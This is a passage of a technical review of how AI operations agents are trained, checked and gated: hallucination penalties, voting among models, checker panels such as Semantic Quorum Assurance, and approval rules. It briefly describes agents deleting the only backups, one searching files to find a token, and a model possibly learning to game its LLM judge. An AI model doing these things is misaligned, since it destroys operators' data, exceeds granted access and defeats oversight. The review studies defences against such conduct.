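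Yang and colleagues also report that the trained model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 41.3% of the test tasks. This comparison is unfair to Claude because the test set contained all 37 tasks that Claude had failed and left out 23 that it had solved. Claude solved 57% of the full set of 86 tasks. By the researchers' own counts, 15 of the 63 test tasks shared a fault type with the training set, although they describe the test faults as new types.

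Another weakness is that a language model judged nearly every part of the reward, including whether each step was sensible to investigate. The trained model could therefore have learned to write steps that look sensible to the judge. *TRACE* (2026) avoids this by training on diagnostic tasks with a known answer that is hidden from the model. A wrong cause earns no credit for the diagnosis. But the model's evidence doesn't affect the reward, so a lucky guess earns as much as a correct answer reached by careful investigation.

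### How training can increase hallucination

Training can make a model more accurate but also more likely to hallucinate. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL to use tools and tested it every 100 steps. As its score on tool tasks rose steadily, it also hallucinated more on requests where no tool was available or the only tools were irrelevant.

Imitation can have a similar effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new facts at first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. A plausible explanation is that examples full of facts that are new to the model train it to make unsupported claims. Fine-tuning on a list of volume names might therefore teach a model to produce names that look right, whether or not the volumes exist.

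Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models makes this worse. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, so optimising a model for these tests teaches it to guess. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded this way, including SWE-bench, which tests how well models fix software. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and extends it to reward models, which score outputs during some kinds of RL. These can favour confident answers even when they are wrong.

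### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

from answering. This is above zero when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the grader sets *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Then 1 + *k* = 1/(1 − *t*), so *k*/(1 + *k*) = *t*.

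The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (although the paper prints 2), and 9 points for 0.9. Kalai and colleagues also want the threshold included in the test's instructions, because otherwise the model has no information about how cautious to be.

An agent usually has a third option, which is to look the answer up. Suppose it needs the name of a log volume and is 70% sure that the name is `app-logs-01`. Suppose also that querying the system leads to the right name 99% of the time and costs 0.05 points for the delay. The expected scores are:

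| Choice | No penalty | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.70 | −2.00 |
| Look it up | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

Looking up the answer is the best choice in both columns, but the penalty raises how confident the agent must be to skip the query. Without a penalty, guessing is better above 94% confidence, and with a penalty of 9 it is better only above 98.5%. An agent that is 95% sure would therefore guess in the first case and check in the second. Rewarding agents for speed makes guessing more attractive because it increases the deduction for each query.

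The penalty should also depend on the command, since a wrong name does far more harm in a deletion than in a query. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework treats all errors as equally bad. An engineer could correct this with thresholds of 0.9 for queries and 0.999 for deletions, which give penalties of 9 and 999.

The rule's main weakness is that it depends on the model's confidence being accurate. In He and Yu's scenario, an agent that was 99.95% sure that "active" meant "unfinished" would pass even the stricter threshold and delete the backups. Kalai and colleagues add that some errors depend on what the user meant, which isn't clear from either the request or the answer. They also point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since an agent whose search fails still benefits from guessing if errors aren't penalized.

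Later work has tried to train and test for better confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model state a confidence *p* with each answer. One of its rewards is

*R* = *v* − (*p* − *v*)²

where *v* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores −0.81, but at 10% confidence it scores only −0.01. The model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. An operator can then choose a threshold after training and discard any answer below it.

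*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a penalty of 4, and so a threshold of 80%, to commercial systems that answer questions from documents. Unlike the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, it doesn't tell the systems about the penalty. This is a good test of what a customer would get, because ordinary users don't state a penalty either.

### When to fine-tune and when to retrieve

Fine-tuning suits knowledge that stays the same across many tasks, such as a company's format for configuration files. It works best when the same kind of task recurs often and a program can check the answers. Retrieval, which puts current documents or data into the model's context, suits knowledge that changes.

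| What the agent needs | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| A stable file format or command language | Fine-tuning, with a validator |
| The usual steps for a frequent, well-understood fault | Fine-tuning or a retrieved runbook |
| Names, owners and sizes of current resources | A query to the live system |
| Changes in a new software version | Retrieval of the current documentation |

A tuned model's training data won't include a volume that someone created this morning, and retraining the model every day to keep up would be slow and expensive. A query gives the current answer in seconds. The methods also work well together, since a tuned model can write the correct format and fill in names from a query.

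Engineers should try cheaper methods, such as retrieval and retrying with error messages, before training a model. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) compared seven agent strategies on 186 Terraform tasks. When the model received error messages and could try again, GPT-4o passed 84.4% of tasks and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model passed 62.9%. These scores can't be compared with TerraFormer's, because TerraFormer was tested on an older version of the benchmark and allowed only one attempt. Jouini also found that retrieval and repair fix different kinds of failure, and that a task was either fixed on the first retry or not at all. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) found that retrieval doesn't help every model equally on Amazon's infrastructure code.

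### Forgetting, outdated commands and retesting

Training on one task can make a model worse at others, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Engineers can reduce this by mixing general tasks into the training data or by limiting how far the model changes. TerraFormer's training does the latter by subtracting

*β* × KL(new model ‖ earlier model)

from the quantity it maximises. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and *β* sets how strongly training resists the change. The "earlier model" here is the one that had already been through imitation, so the penalty doesn't protect abilities lost in that first stage. With LoRA, engineers can remove the adapter and get the original model back, but any forgetting remains while the adapter is in use.

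A tuned model also keeps writing commands for the software version it learned. Kubernetes 1.22, for example, stopped accepting an old form of the resource that routes web traffic, but a model trained on earlier manifests would still tend to produce that form. The checks can go out of date in the same way. The manifest study used the schema for version 1.30.0 both to select training examples and to grade the results, so the model would still score 91.5% on that test even after a later version started rejecting some of its manifests. Engineers therefore have to update the validator whenever they upgrade the cluster, and then retest the model.

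Teams should retest the model after changing the base model, the adapter or the prompt. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so moving to a newer base model requires training a new adapter. The test should use real requests that were not in the training data, report results separately for each type of task, and run the untuned model with the same prompt for comparison. It should also include requests for resources that don't exist and incidents where the right response is to do nothing, because a model can get better at ordinary tasks while getting worse at these.

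## Voting among several runs or several models

Engineers can also leave a model as it is and combine several answers to the same question into one decision. They call this an *ensemble*. The answers can come from repeated runs of one model or from different models. Unlike retrying, voting doesn't require the harness to recognise a failed run. However, voting helps only if the runs or models make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones.

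### Voting on an answer and voting on an action

*Self-consistency* is the standard example of voting on an answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write out several different lines of reasoning for each question, each ending in an answer, and kept the most common answer. This improved the results of all four models they tested, without extra training. It works best when faulty reasoning leads to many different wrong answers, so that no single one gets many votes.

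Several agents could vote in the same way on which component caused an incident. They can investigate at the same time if they only read from the live system, but they can't each try a remedy on it, so they have to vote before any of them changes it.

In the other kind of vote, one agent proposes an action and several *checkers* vote on whether it may run. A checker is a model that reads the proposal and the evidence and replies "approve" or "reject". Even if five agents correctly agree that a full disk caused an outage, the deletion that one of them proposes could be unsafe. A wrong approval can destroy data, while a wrong rejection usually just delays the work, so an operator may want to require more than a simple majority to approve an action.

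### Matching differently worded commands

Before a harness can count votes on an answer, it has to know which answers are the same. These three commands all delete the same directory:

```
rm -rf /var/log/app/old
rm -r -f /var/log/app/old
cd /var/log/app && rm -fr old
```

A program that compares text would count them as three different answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, required exact matches, which was practical because their task had short answers in a fixed format. For other tasks, they suggest having a language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing. This is risky for commands, because the model might treat `app-logs-01` and `app-logs-10` as the same volume. With typed tool calls, the harness can write every path out in full, put the fields in a standard order, and compare the results exactly.

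The harness should compare whole calls and not hold a separate vote on each field. Suppose three runs propose the following:

| Run | Action | Volume | Files older than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delete | `app-logs-01` | 90 days |
| 2 | compress | `app-logs-01` | 7 days |
| 3 | delete | `app-cache-01` | 7 days |

Voting on each field separately would produce a call that deletes files over 7 days old from `app-logs-01`, which none of the runs proposed. If the harness compares whole calls instead, it finds three different answers and no majority, so it should ask a person.

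Approval votes avoid the matching problem because every checker judges the same proposal. In He and Yu's system, each vote also includes a *hash*, a short code calculated from the proposal's contents, so nobody can apply the vote to an altered version.

### The majority formula

Suppose *n* voters each make an error with probability *e*, independently of one another, and *n* is odd. The probability that exactly *k* particular voters are wrong and the rest are right is *eᵏ*(1 − *e*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose those voters, and the majority is wrong when *k* is more than half of *n*. The majority's error rate is therefore

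*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *eᵏ*(1 − *e*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

with the sum taken over every *k* greater than *n*/2. For five voters with an error rate of 20%:

| Voters who are wrong | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² | 5.12% |
| 4 | 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 | 0.64% |
| 5 | 0.2⁵ | 0.03% |
| 3 or more | | 5.8% |

Five voters therefore make less than a third as many errors as one. The error rate approaches zero as the number of independent voters grows. This result, published in 1785, is called the Condorcet jury theorem. It applies only if each voter is right more than half the time. If each has an error rate of 60%, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time, and adding voters raises that rate.

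### Cases that fool every voter

The formula fails when voters have *correlated errors*, meaning that they are wrong on the same cases more often than independence would predict. Suppose 10% of cases fool every voter, perhaps because a directory has a misleading name, and each voter's total error rate is still 20%. On the other 90% of cases, each voter must then have an error rate of

(0.20 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 11.1%

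If the voters are independent on those cases, a majority of five is wrong on 1.15% of them. The total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0115, or 11.0%. More voters hardly help:

| Voters | Majority error, independent | Majority error, 10% of cases fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 10.0% |

An operator who tested only single voters couldn't tell these two situations apart, because every voter has the same 20% error rate in both.

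A case doesn't have to fool everyone to defeat a large vote. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If a confusing alert only raises each voter's error rate to 40%, enough voters will still get it right, though five would be wrong 32% of the time. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a similar limit for cases whose difficulty varies smoothly:

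lowest possible error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*) / √*ρ*)

Here *α* is each voter's accuracy, *ρ* is the correlation in how hard the voters find each case, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 80% and a *ρ* of 0.5 give a limit of 11.7%.

Researchers often summarise shared errors with a correlation between each pair of voters, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if both are always wrong on the same cases. In the example above, two voters are both wrong on 11.1% of cases instead of the expected 4%, which gives a correlation of 0.44. They then convert the average correlation *r* into an effective number of votes:

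*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

When the correlation between voters is 0.44, five voters reduce chance variation in the vote as much as 1.8 independent voters would, and adding more voters can't raise that number above 2.3. These figures don't give the majority's accuracy.

### How often real models share errors

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them.

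In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine counted as only 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%), whereas independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models gave the same verdict, which happened on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

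Some of those errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. But the correlation was slightly higher (0.44) on a test with clearer answers, in which judges chose the better of two responses. On that test, the panel got 92.7% right and the best single model 95.5%. An operator can't know in advance which model will be best, so this comparison favours the single model a little.

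Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several panels, some of them with newer models, on the same 400 pairs of responses:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one member | Correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
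| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest models came from three different companies, yet they shared errors far more often than chance would predict. Adding five weak models to the six frontier ones doubled the number of effective votes and slightly improved the majority vote. But the three strongest models alone did better than all eleven, with only 1.4 effective votes. On a second test, of response safety, the panel of eleven did best, scoring 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three strongest. An operator therefore can't choose a panel by its effective votes alone.

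Weak models can also outvote a strong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested all 455 possible three-model panels drawn from 15 models. On the harder of two question sets, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the panel's best model.

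Chen also measured how often every model fails at once, which limits any method that selects one of the models' answers. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), and all 18 models in a programming test failed on 5 of 63 problems (7.9%). These counts are small, but question format made a clear difference. At least one model answered each of 79 science questions correctly when the models could choose from a list, but all of them failed on 10 when they had to write their own answers. Commands in an unrestricted shell are more like written answers, so the maximum accuracy of voting on them is probably lower than multiple-choice tests suggest.

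*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. The high correlations between models may overstate their shared mistakes, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

Repeated runs of one model tend to share even more errors than different models do. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models each estimated quantities, such as those in back-of-the-envelope problems, 30 times. Combining a model's 30 estimates typically reduced the error by only 1 to 2%. If the runs had differed only by random, unbiased errors, the error would have fallen by 57 to 85%. Similarly, in the diagnosis tests by Bi and colleagues, most of the stronger model's failures recurred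 in all three runs.

The evidence therefore favours panels of different models with similar accuracy. When Chen matched the models' accuracy, three different models beat three runs of the best model by an average of 2.7 points. The gain is small for the extra work of maintaining three models. On mathematics problems where the models' errors were more alike, it fell to 2 points, which could be due to chance.

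### Voting on every step of a long task

Meyerson and colleagues show how well voting can work when errors are random. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with a stack of discs and three pegs. The player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving 20 discs to another peg takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move counts as failure.

They used a separate call to a fairly small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the position it would lead to. The harness kept asking until one answer had *k* more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

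*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)

A small lead is enough if errors are rare. For a model that is wrong once in 1,000 moves, the formula gives:

| Lead required | Wrong moves after voting | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | almost zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

With a lead of three votes, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

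The harness also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Malformed replies often contained confused reasoning, and when the researchers used a program to repair them instead, more moves had two wrong votes in a row. A harness that collects votes should therefore reject a malformed answer and ask again, even if its meaning seems obvious.

In an earlier sample of 10,000 moves, two independent runs never got the same move wrong. But in the full solution, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

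An incident lacks most of the features that made this possible:

| Towers of Hanoi | An incident |
|---|---|
| Every prompt contains a strategy that works | The agent has to find the cause and choose a remedy |
| The prompt describes the whole position | The context contains a small part of the system's state |
| Only the harness moves the discs | Other people and programs change the system |
| Each move has one correct answer, which the harness can match exactly | Several remedies may work, and agents can word each one differently |

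The incomplete context is the most serious difference. If nothing in the context explains what `/backups/active/` means, a thousand voters may misread it in the same way, and the wrong command would then win by the required lead. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, such as forming a plan, from execution, and say they tested only execution.

The paper also acknowledges that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. The same is true of many similar operations tasks. If the procedure is known and all the necessary information is available, engineers can usually write a script, which needs no votes. Step-by-step voting is more useful for small jobs that need some reading but have a definite answer, such as extracting a volume's name from a support ticket.

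### Majority or unanimous approval

For an approval vote, an operator has to consider two error rates. The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and the *false-block rate* is the share of safe actions that it stops. Suppose three independent checkers each miss 20% of unsafe actions and block 5% of safe ones. If an action needs all three approvals, an unsafe one gets through only when all three miss it:

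0.20³ = 0.8%

A safe action runs only if none of them blocks it, so the false-block rate is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

In a stream of 1,000 actions, 20 of them unsafe, the expected results are:

| Rule | Miss rate | False-block rate | Unsafe actions that run | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 5% | 4 | 49 |
| Two of three approve | 10.4% | 0.7% | 2.1 | 7 |
| All three approve | 0.8% | 14.3% | 0.2 | 140 |

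Requiring a unanimous vote makes sense for deletions, where one missed error may do more harm than 140 delays. A majority vote would be more sensible for restarting a service that has several copies.

When an action needs approval from all three checkers, correlated errors raise the miss rate but lower the false-block rate. If 10% of unsafe actions fool every checker and each checker still misses 20% in total, the combined miss rate rises from 0.8% to 10.1%. If all three block the same 5% of safe actions, the combined false-block rate falls from 14.3% to 5%.

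Even an exact correlation doesn't tell an operator which rule to choose. Imagine that three checkers each miss 20 of 100 unsafe actions, and that each pair shares 10 of those misses. The shared misses could be the same 10 actions for all three checkers, or a different 10 for each pair:

| | Same 10 fool all three | Each pair shares a different 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two checkers | 0.375 | 0.375 |
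| Missed by the majority | 10 | 30 |
| Missed under unanimity | 10 | 0 |

Chen proves that, in general, correlations between pairs of voters don't determine how often all the voters fail together. Hossain and colleagues found that different patterns of shared errors favour different voting methods, and they recommend using a small set of cases with known answers to choose a method. For an approval gate, those cases should include enough unsafe actions to measure how often every checker wrongly approves one.

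### Semantic Quorum Assurance

The most detailed test of voting on operational commands is by He and Yu, whose scenario about the deleted backups appeared earlier. Their system, Semantic Quorum Assurance, works as follows:

1. An agent writes a proposal that names the resource, the operation and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. It attaches a record of what it read and which tools it used.
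2. Software scores how much harm the action could do and selects two, four or seven checkers accordingly. It avoids checkers whose past errors were too similar.
3. Each checker receives the proposal, the evidence and a read-only snapshot of the relevant parts of the system. It has no access to the live system, and returns a vote with a reason.
4. The software weights each approval by the checker's authority in that field and by a confidence score based largely on its past accuracy. The total has to reach a threshold, which is higher for riskier actions.
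5. Some checkers have a veto. If one of them rejects the action with high confidence, the action stops whatever the total.
6. A separate gate verifies the signed votes and applies the change.

The gate also excludes votes from before the latest recorded change to that part of the system. This gives some protection against stale evidence, although a disk that fails on its own might not count as a recorded change.

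The checkers have six roles: security auditor, Kubernetes operator, database administrator, permissions and compliance reviewer, cost and reliability reviewer, and backup and recovery reviewer. Each role is a block of instructions in the prompt. The checkers run on two frontier models from different providers, a compact model, and a locally hosted model for code.

He and Yu generated 500 scenarios from templates, covering Kubernetes, databases, and permissions and network security. They used 100 to set the weights and thresholds and kept 400 for testing. The main results exclude 30 ambiguous test scenarios, which leaves 250 safe and 120 unsafe ones. Each of these ran five times, for a total of 1,850 trials.

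| Method | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Static rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-review by the proposing model | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one compact model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel approved about 2 of the 600 unsafe trials, compared with 111 for self-review. It also blocked fewer safe actions. The panel of copies was no better than self-review at catching unsafe actions, which fits the evidence that copies share errors.

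The median delay ranged from 1.45 seconds for low-risk actions to 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones. The average cost was about half a cent for a low-risk check and 8 cents for a high-risk one. The cost is low for a deletion or a change of permissions, but the delay is too long for a system that makes thousands of decisions a second.

He and Yu also removed parts of the system one at a time. The panel approved 3.7% of unsafe actions without vetoes and 2.1% without confidence weighting. When generic roles replaced the specialised ones, it approved 14.8% of unsafe actions and blocked 15.1% of safe ones, so much of the improvement seems to come from telling each checker what to look for. He and Yu call these results preliminary.

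Results are likely to be worse in production. The same two researchers, He and Yu, designed the system, wrote the templates and labelled the scenarios. Some of the unsafe templates also match reviewers' roles. They include deleting the only usable backup and granting excessive permissions, and the panel has one reviewer for backups and another for permissions. A real system will sometimes produce a hazard that no reviewer is assigned to check.

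The test was also easier than the original backup scenario. In the test's example of an unsafe deletion, the snapshot shows that the volume holds the only copy from which the database can be restored. The agent in the original scenario didn't have this information. If the snapshot had contained only the name `/backups/active/`, all seven checkers could have misinterpreted it in the same way.

The static rules were also at a disadvantage because they saw only the request and its metadata, not the snapshot. He and Yu's labels came from fixed tests that did use the system's state, so ordinary code with the same information might have caught many of the unsafe actions. The 34.7% miss rate given for the rules also looks wrong. Fixed rules should give the same verdict in all five runs, so they could have missed 41 of the 120 unsafe scenarios (34.2%) or 42 (35.0%), but nothing in between.

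The 120 unsafe scenarios are also too few to rule out a shared blind spot. If 2.5% of all unsafe actions fooled the whole panel every time, there would still be a 5% chance that none of them appeared in the test. Running each scenario five times doesn't reduce that chance.

He and Yu simulated panels with different correlations between the checkers' errors. The mixed panel's miss rate rose from 0.1% for independent checkers to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% at 1. These figures may be too low, because the simulation used a kind of statistical model that, according to Chen, underestimates how often all the checkers fail together. The underestimate grows with the number of checkers, so it is probably modest for a panel of seven.

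He and Yu included human review only as an assumed delay, with a median of 12 minutes. They did not measure how accurately people would have judged the same actions, so the results don't show whether the panel is safer than an engineer.

The comparison between the two panels also does not show that diversity caused the improvement. The panel of copies used only the compact model, while the mixed panel also included two frontier models, so the mixed panel was stronger as well as more varied. Testing a panel of copies of one frontier model would separate the two explanations. A single frontier model with the instructions for all six roles is also worth testing, since it would be simpler to run than a panel and might catch most of the same errors.

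## Deciding which actions need approval

An agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, and most of them only read data. Sending every command to a panel of models or an engineer would slow the work down and catch few extra errors. Operators therefore require approval for only some actions. The harness must determine which actions to hold at an *approval gate*, where they wait until a rule, a model or a person allows them.

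### Deny, allow or review

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a sorting method with three steps:

1. If a deny rule matches the action, the harness blocks it.
2. Otherwise, if an allow rule matches, the harness runs it.
3. If no rule matches, the harness holds the action for a person.

The order matters because rules can overlap. Suppose one rule lets the agent delete files over 30 days old and another forbids deletions on the backup volume. An old backup matches both, and the harness blocks its deletion only if it checks deny rules first. The third step sends any action that nobody foresaw to a reviewer instead of letting it run.

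An operator might set these rules for four common actions:

| Action | Deny | Allow | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log | Logs known to contain passwords | Other logs | |
| Scale a web service | Fewer than 2 copies | 2 to 10 copies, if the service is healthy and within its quota | More than 10 copies |
| Change a firewall rule | Opening a database to the whole internet | | Any other change |
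| Delete a backup | The last copy that engineers have successfully restored | | Any other backup |

In He and Yu's scenario, no rule allows the agent to delete a backup, so the harness would at least hold the deletion for a reviewer, regardless of what "active" means. Read access also needs some limits, since the PocketOS agent found its token by searching through files.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a working policy of this kind. The system lets scientists use agents to build and run large computations on shared clusters. The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project and data directories without asking. Writing anywhere else in the user's home directory needs approval, because the agent could otherwise change its own permission settings. Submitting a computation to the cluster also needs approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation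 for routine commands. Thareja and colleagues want evidence that the agent can do a type of action reliably without correction before they stop requiring approval for it. They have built a way to collect this evidence from user feedback but had no results when they wrote the paper.

### What makes an action risky

Operators can't write a rule for every action, so they also need a general way to judge risk. He and Yu score each proposed change on five factors, from 0 to 1:

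| Factor | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Blast radius (*B*) | The change affects a large part of the system |
| Privilege (*P*) | The change requires a powerful account |
| Irreversibility (*I*) | Nobody can undo the change |
| Data sensitivity (*D*) | The change touches confidential data |
| Uncertainty (*U*) | The agent's evidence is thin, old or incomplete |

They combine the first four into a base score, and then raise it if the evidence is uncertain:

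base = max(*B* × *P*, *γI*, *λD*)

*R* = 1 − (1 − base)(1 − *ηU*)

The operator chooses the weights *γ*, *λ* and *η*, each between 0 and 1. With invented scores for each factor and weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the results are:

| Change | *B* | *P* | *I* | *D* | *U* | Base | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale a service from 4 copies to 6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Open a database to the internet | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
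| Delete the backups | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The formula uses the maximum because one serious danger is enough to make an action risky. Averaging the first four factors would score the backup deletion at 0.50, below the firewall change at 0.68, because the deletion affects only one directory and doesn't need a very powerful account. Uncertainty can make even a mild change worth reviewing. If the agent had no recent measurements of the service (*U* = 1), the score for scaling it would rise from 0.08 to 0.52.

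These numbers depend heavily on judgement. He and Yu give no values for the three weights, and lowering *γ* from 0.9 to 0.4 would cut the score of the backup deletion from 0.92 to 0.52. The factor scores are mostly judgement too, although the paper sets irreversibility at 1 for deleting raw files or dropping a database. Multiplying blast radius by privilege is debatable, because a change that affects the whole system through a low-privilege account would get a low score.

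The score does help in the backup case, because software can rate the deletion as dangerous without interpreting the directory's name. It only has to detect that the command deletes files. But deleting a temporary file would get the same base score of 0.9. Operators therefore need allow rules for routine deletions, or reviewers will have to approve all of them.

### When a review is worth its cost

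A score ranks actions, but the operator still has to choose a cut-off. One way is to compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent. Suppose an action is wrong with probability *e*, a wrong action costs *L*, a reviewer catches a share *d* of wrong actions, and each review costs *c*. The expected costs are:

without review: *eL*

with review: *c* + *e*(1 − *d*)*L*

Review is cheaper when

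*c* < *e* × *d* × *L*

For an action with a 1% chance of error and a possible loss of $50,000, a reviewer who catches half of all errors prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × $50,000, or $250. Ten minutes of an engineer's time costs much less than that, so the review is worthwhile. If the possible error is starting two unneeded servers, which wastes $20, review prevents an expected loss of only 10 cents. That is too little to pay for an engineer, but slightly more than the 8 cents that a high-risk check cost in He and Yu's system.

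The cost of a review includes the delay and any safe actions the reviewer blocks. He and Yu assumed that a review would typically take 12 minutes and that one in 20 would take over 45. During an outage that costs $100 a minute, the typical wait costs $1,200, far more than the $250 the review is worth. Operators may therefore want to let the agent take easily reversible steps during an outage, such as switching off a new feature, without waiting for approval.

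*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives a simpler version of the cost rule. An agent should ask for help when its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the loss from a mistake. For a $250 review and a $50,000 loss, the threshold is 99.5%. This assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer catches only a fraction *d* of mistakes, the threshold is 1 − *c*/(*dL*), which is 99% when *d* is 50%.

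The calculation changes if the reviewer takes over the whole task. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior model can hand its work to a senior one. Near the end of a task, the junior should do so only if its chance of success is more than *c*/*L* below the senior's. If the junior is right 97% of the time and the senior 95%, handing over lowers the chance of success. But a reviewer at an approval gate only stops or allows an action, so one who misses half of all errors can still be useful.

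The rule also implies that operators should review all actions of a given type or none of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a simple model, then adds the possibility that an unreviewed error causes errors in later unreviewed actions. In that case, it can be best to review only some of the actions. In one example, where the basic harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, the best choice is to review about a fifth of actions. The paper presents this as a conceptual model, so the exact share means little. Reviewing a random sample also helps the operator estimate *e*.

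The catch rate, *d*, may also fall as reviewers get more requests, so sending them many harmless requests can make them miss more of the dangerous ones. If *d* falls from 50% to 20%, the $250 review is worth only $100. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes this effect when choosing a cut-off.

### Rare and very large losses

The cost rule is unreliable when most errors are cheap and a few are very expensive. Suppose 99 out of 100 errors cost $1,000 each and the other costs $4.9 million. The average loss is still about $50,000, so a review is still worth $250. But an operator's estimate of that average from past errors could easily be far off.

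At a 1% error rate, 10,000 actions would produce about 100 errors. There is a 37% chance that none of them is the expensive kind, in which case the operator would estimate the average loss per error at $1,000 and conclude that a review is worth only $5. There is also an 18% chance of exactly two expensive errors, which would raise the estimated value of a review to almost $500. Collecting more data is not a good solution, because each expensive error costs $4.9 million.

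An average also doesn't account for whether the company can survive the loss. A large cloud provider might absorb one loss of $4.9 million in every 10,000 actions, but the same loss could bankrupt a small firm. If an action could destroy the only copy of important data, the operator should block it or require approval regardless of the calculation. The cost rule is more useful for frequent actions with moderate losses, where past errors give a reasonable estimate.

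### The agent's own confidence

An agent could estimate its chance of error and ask for approval when it is unsure. This works only if its confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that when it gives actions a 90% chance of success, about 90% of them succeed.

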